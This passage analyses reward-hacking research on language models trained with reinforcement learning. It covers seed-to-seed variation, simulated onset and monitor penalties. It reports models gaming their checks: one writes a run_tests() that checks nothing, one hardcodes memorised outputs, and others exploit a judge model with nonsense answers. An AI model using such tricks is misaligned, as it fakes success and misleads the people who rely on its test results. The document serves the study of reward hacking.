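Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3 language models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems from the website LeetCode. They made 325 runs under 33 recipes, each specifying the starting model, the problems and their order, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of answers per problem. The runs produced more than 19 million answers and took about 9,000 GPU-hours.

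Most of the runs (305) had the "overwrite" loophole. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but does not show the function. A model can write its own run_tests() that checks nothing, and the loophole check will run that version. The other 20 runs had the "lazy" loophole, in which the loophole check uses only the examples printed in the prompt. One model, asked to count the ways to colour a grid, wrote a program that returned memorised answers for three grid sizes and zero for all others.

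A program labelled each answer as correct, hacking or other. The labels depend on more than the reward. Under the overwrite loophole, an answer counts as hacking if its test function would accept an empty placeholder solution, even when the code itself solves the problem. Under the stricter lazy rule, an answer counts as hacking only if its code passes every example in the prompt and none of the remaining tests, so code that memorises the examples and happens to pass one more test counts as "other".

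With these labels, Deng and colleagues could measure onset, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the answers contain a hack. Onset varied across recipes and seeds. A model that hacked more before training did not always reach onset sooner. Generating more answers per problem could make onset earlier, probably because a rare hack then has more chances to appear and earn reward.

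### Simulating onset

Full training runs are expensive, so Deng and colleagues built a simulator that predicts onset without training the language model. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that the next answer will be correct, hacking or other. The starting values come from answers that the model gives before reinforcement learning. Each simulated step then has three parts:

1. Take the problems that the recipe schedules for this step, and draw outcomes at random from the stored probabilities.
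2. Give each outcome its reward and compute its advantage, as GRPO would.
3. Update the probabilities for all problems, including those not in the batch, because a model that learns to hack one problem may become more likely to hack others.

In outline, the update is

S_next ∝ α(B) · S + β(B),

where S is the table of probabilities and B is the batch of outcomes. The factor α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and β adds new ones. (The actual program applies the update to log-odds and smooths it over time.) Deng and colleagues fitted α and β to ten runs of the smaller model under one recipe.

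They tested the simulator on eight other recipes, all for the larger model, with ten seeds each. For comparison, they randomly split each recipe's ten runs in half and used one half's median onset to predict the other's. They repeated the split 100 times and simulated each recipe 100 times.

| Measure | Five real runs | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 23.5% | 11.3% |
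| Loss in predicting the 20th percentile of onset (lower is better) | 0.083 | 0.079 |
| Correlation between predicted and observed ranking of recipes | 0.67 | 0.85 |

Both methods had an error of exactly zero for one recipe, which had a lower learning rate. When a run never reaches onset, Deng and colleagues record its final step as the onset, so probably none of those ten runs reached it. Without that recipe, the average errors are about 27% and 13%.

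### How little five runs reveal about onset

A simulator fitted to a smaller model could predict a recipe better than five real runs of that recipe because five-run medians are noisy, and the target in this test is itself a median of only five runs. If the two halves differ by 24% on average, any single forecast must have an average error of about 12% or more. This limit is approximate because each error is divided by the observed median. The simulator's error of 11% is therefore about as low as the test allows. The test is stronger evidence that five-run medians are noisy than that the simulator is accurate.

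As a rough estimate, if onsets were normally distributed, an average difference of 27% between two five-run medians would imply a standard deviation of about 45% of the typical onset. Reducing the standard error of the median to 10% would then take about 30 runs. With five runs per recipe, even the order of the recipes is unreliable, as the correlation of 0.67 indicates.

The simulator also needs less compute. Its ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while five runs of the larger model under a single recipe take about 245. Deng and colleagues used it to choose four new orderings of the training problems. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average under these orderings than under four standard ones. Part of that delay may reflect a weak baseline, since one of the standard orderings put the problems most prone to hacking first.

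### One exploit learned at different times

Runs that would all end up with the same strategy can form two clusters if training stops too soon, as with the late jumps described earlier. Suppose every parcel robot eventually makes a quick switch to waving a parcel at the sensor, and the times when the switches start are normally distributed with a mean of 10 million training steps and a standard deviation of 4 million. This relative spread is similar to the estimate above.

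| Training stops after | Share of robots that wave | Expected number in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million steps | 11% | 2 |
| 8 million steps | 31% | 6 |
| 10 million steps | 50% | 10 |
| 14 million steps | 84% | 17 |
| 20 million steps | 99% | 20 |

A researcher who stopped training at 5 million steps would expect about two runs with returns near 200 and 18 with returns near 100. These results would look much like those of the 20 runs in the first section, although here every seed eventually leads to the exploit.

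Recording the step at which a strategy first appears lets researchers treat a run without it as "not yet" rather than "never". However, if three of ten runs end before the strategy appears, using the final step as their onset leaves the median correct but makes the mean too low.

### How many runs developed a hack

Some studies report how many runs learned an exploit, which the reproducibility papers left out. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, introduced the overwrite loophole that Deng and colleagues later used, and trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with three seeds per setup. They call a run hacked if hacking answers outnumber correct ones in a training step. Without countermeasures, all three runs were hacked after roughly 80 to 100 steps.

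Wong and colleagues also tried using a monitor to flag suspicious answers, then either subtracting points from those answers or removing them from training. When a monitor that was right 90% of the time set the penalties, the trained models hacked in 15% of answers on average, and one of the three runs was hacked. In most runs, the model either barely hacked or hacked in 40% to 60% of answers, so the 15% average probably comes from one run near 45% and two near zero, and isn't close to any of them. They warn that they would often have drawn the wrong conclusion from a single run.

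*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the result for every seed in one experiment. A model with 4 billion parameters wrote short Python programs and earned reward for passing one visible test, minus a small penalty for long code. The other tests were hidden. Ten runs had no countermeasure, and ten had a penalty based on a classifier that reads the model's internal activations for signs of dishonesty. Jiang and colleagues labelled a run as collapsed if it passed the visible test on fewer than 5% of problems, as hacking if that pass rate exceeded the pass rate on all tests by more than 30 points, and otherwise as honest.

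| Result after 120 steps | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking runs | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Collapsed runs | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Honest runs | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Average pass rate on the visible test | 68.5% | 50.2% |
| Average pass rate on all tests | 1.2% | 28.5% |

Training without the penalty scores 18 points higher on the visible test but 27 points lower when judged on all tests. This resembles the invented comparison of two parcel algorithms, in which the one with the higher return delivered fewer parcels.

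The unpenalised runs also form two clear clusters. Seven passed the visible test on 90% to 100% of problems, and three on 0% to 8%. Each of the seven passed all the tests on just one problem in 60, but someone who had only the visible-test scores would probably count seven successes and three failures.

The labels have weaknesses too. The one "honest" run without a penalty did not pass all the tests on any problem, and was labeled honest only because it did slightly too well to count as collapsed. One of the two hacking runs in the penalty group exceeded the 30-point limit by 3 points, and it solved about as many problems as the typical honest run. The pass rates behind each label are therefore worth publishing too.

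In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. A second language model judged its answers and supplied the only reward. Some judges accept nonsense, such as a lone opening brace. The model being trained almost never wrote such answers on its own, so the researchers planted 14 kinds of them in its earlier training data. It then learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 runs on easy ones. Three control runs on hard problems, without planted answers, produced no exploit.

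The advantage formula probably explains the difference between hard and easy problems. When most honest attempts fail, an accepted hack's reward is far above its group's average. Lyu and colleagues estimate that accepted hacks received about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

They also found a way to predict which exploit would appear first. For each planted answer, they multiplied the number of answers generated per step (256) by the share that take this form and the share of those that the judge accepts. If 2% of answers take the form and the judge accepts 60% of them, the product is about 3 rewarded hacks per step. In all 12 exploited runs, the first exploit was the one with the highest product. Doubling the product roughly halved the time to onset, so whether a run showed an exploit before the 300-step cutoff depended partly on how quickly the exploit emerged.

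The 12 of 21 figure combines results from different judges, and the planted amounts changed with the seed, so it is not a frequency for one repeated experiment. The same caution applies to a comparison of a judge with its fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers, yet the model exploited it in 3 of 3 runs on hard problems, against 1 of 3 for the original. In three additional runs, a second exploit had replaced the first by the end of training, so the type of exploit can also depend on when a run stops.

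| Study | Setup | Runs that hacked | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | No countermeasure | 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| Wong and colleagues | Answers flagged by a language model removed | 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |
| Wong and colleagues | Penalty from a classifier of activations | 0 of 3 | 0% to 71% |
| Jiang and colleagues | No penalty | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Penalty | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
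| Lyu and colleagues | Planted answers, hard problems | 12 of 21 | Not applicable, as the setups differ |

The intervals are wide, and with three seeds it is hard to distinguish a countermeasure that always works from one that usually fails. Even with ten seeds for each countermeasure, 7 successes against 2 gives p = 0.07 on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two proportions.

The counts are also hard to compare because each study classifies runs by its own rule. If 30% of a run's answers are hacks, 20% are correct and 50% are simply wrong, Wong and colleagues count the run as hacked, but under Deng and colleagues' rule it has not reached onset. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that reports of reward hacking state the number of independent runs, the rule for identifying an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists after someone closes the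 loophole.

A paper can measure hacking without reporting how many runs hacked. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* tracks the hacked share q but reports means and standard deviations over five seeds. If one run hacked in every accepted answer and the other four never did, the mean would be 20% with a standard deviation of 45 points, and readers would have to guess that a single run was responsible.

### Separate scores outside language models

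Researchers have also begun to score other kinds of agents separately from their reward, as was done in a few grid worlds in 2017. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained agents to defend simulated computer networks under several different reward functions. Returns from different reward functions are not comparable, so they counted the compromised machines partway through each time step and again at the end, and used the higher count as the score. If an attacker takes over a third machine and the defender restores one before the step ends, the usual reward reflects two compromised machines, but the separate score is three.

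Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents per setting and found that simple rewards often produced better defenders than elaborate ones. In one simulator, the reward that performed best on average gave a point when no machine was compromised, took one away when all were, and was otherwise zero. They say that earlier work had relied on the mean and variance of episode rewards. Their own score is closer to what a defender cares about, but they still average it and do not sort the 25 agents by strategy.

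*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) records whether an agent hacks, behaves as intended or fails. The task is a small grid world in which an agent can block a camera and then collect a reward twice. MONA is a training method that limits how far ahead the agent plans and relies on an overseer's approval to account for later consequences. In data released with the original MONA work, agents hacked in 91.5% of episodes under ordinary training and in none under MONA, where they behaved as intended in 99.9%.

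Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with learned ones. The best of these pilot runs had no hacking, but the agent did what was intended in only 11.9% of episodes. The pilots lasted at most 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original work, and most used a single seed. One run without a hack is compatible, at the 95% level, with an exploit that appears in up to 95% of runs. Heath acknowledges that the agents may have been too poorly trained to hack. Readers can easily see this possibility from the low rate of intended behaviour, but the best run would have looked like a complete success if Heath had reported only the hacking rate.

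### What the labels can miss

A detector finds only the hacks its designers thought of, as with the hidden scores in the grid worlds. In Deng and colleagues' data, an answer that uses an unfamiliar trick would probably be labelled "other", or "correct" if it also fooled the full tests. Their simulator has the same limit, because it learns from labelled runs and assumes the new recipe draws on the same pool of problems.

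The label "hacking" can also cover several strategies. Wong and colleagues saw models skip the tests, print results instead of checking them, and write false test cases to match their own wrong answers. Finding out whether runs with different seeds learn different strategies would require finer categories, and those would not carry over to the mathematics judge or the camera.

The models in these counts all belong to the Qwen family and have at most 4 billion parameters. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that the tendency to hack varies substantially between models even under identical training. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that it was unexpectedly difficult to get Qwen models to hack through reinforcement learning, although Qwen models in Wong and colleagues' runs did so within 100 steps. The tasks may explain the difference. EleutherAI used 26 types of exploit, while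 Wong and colleagues put the same loophole in every problem, so a model that found it once could use it everywhere. In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiments, GPT-OSS models carried hacking over to new coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.
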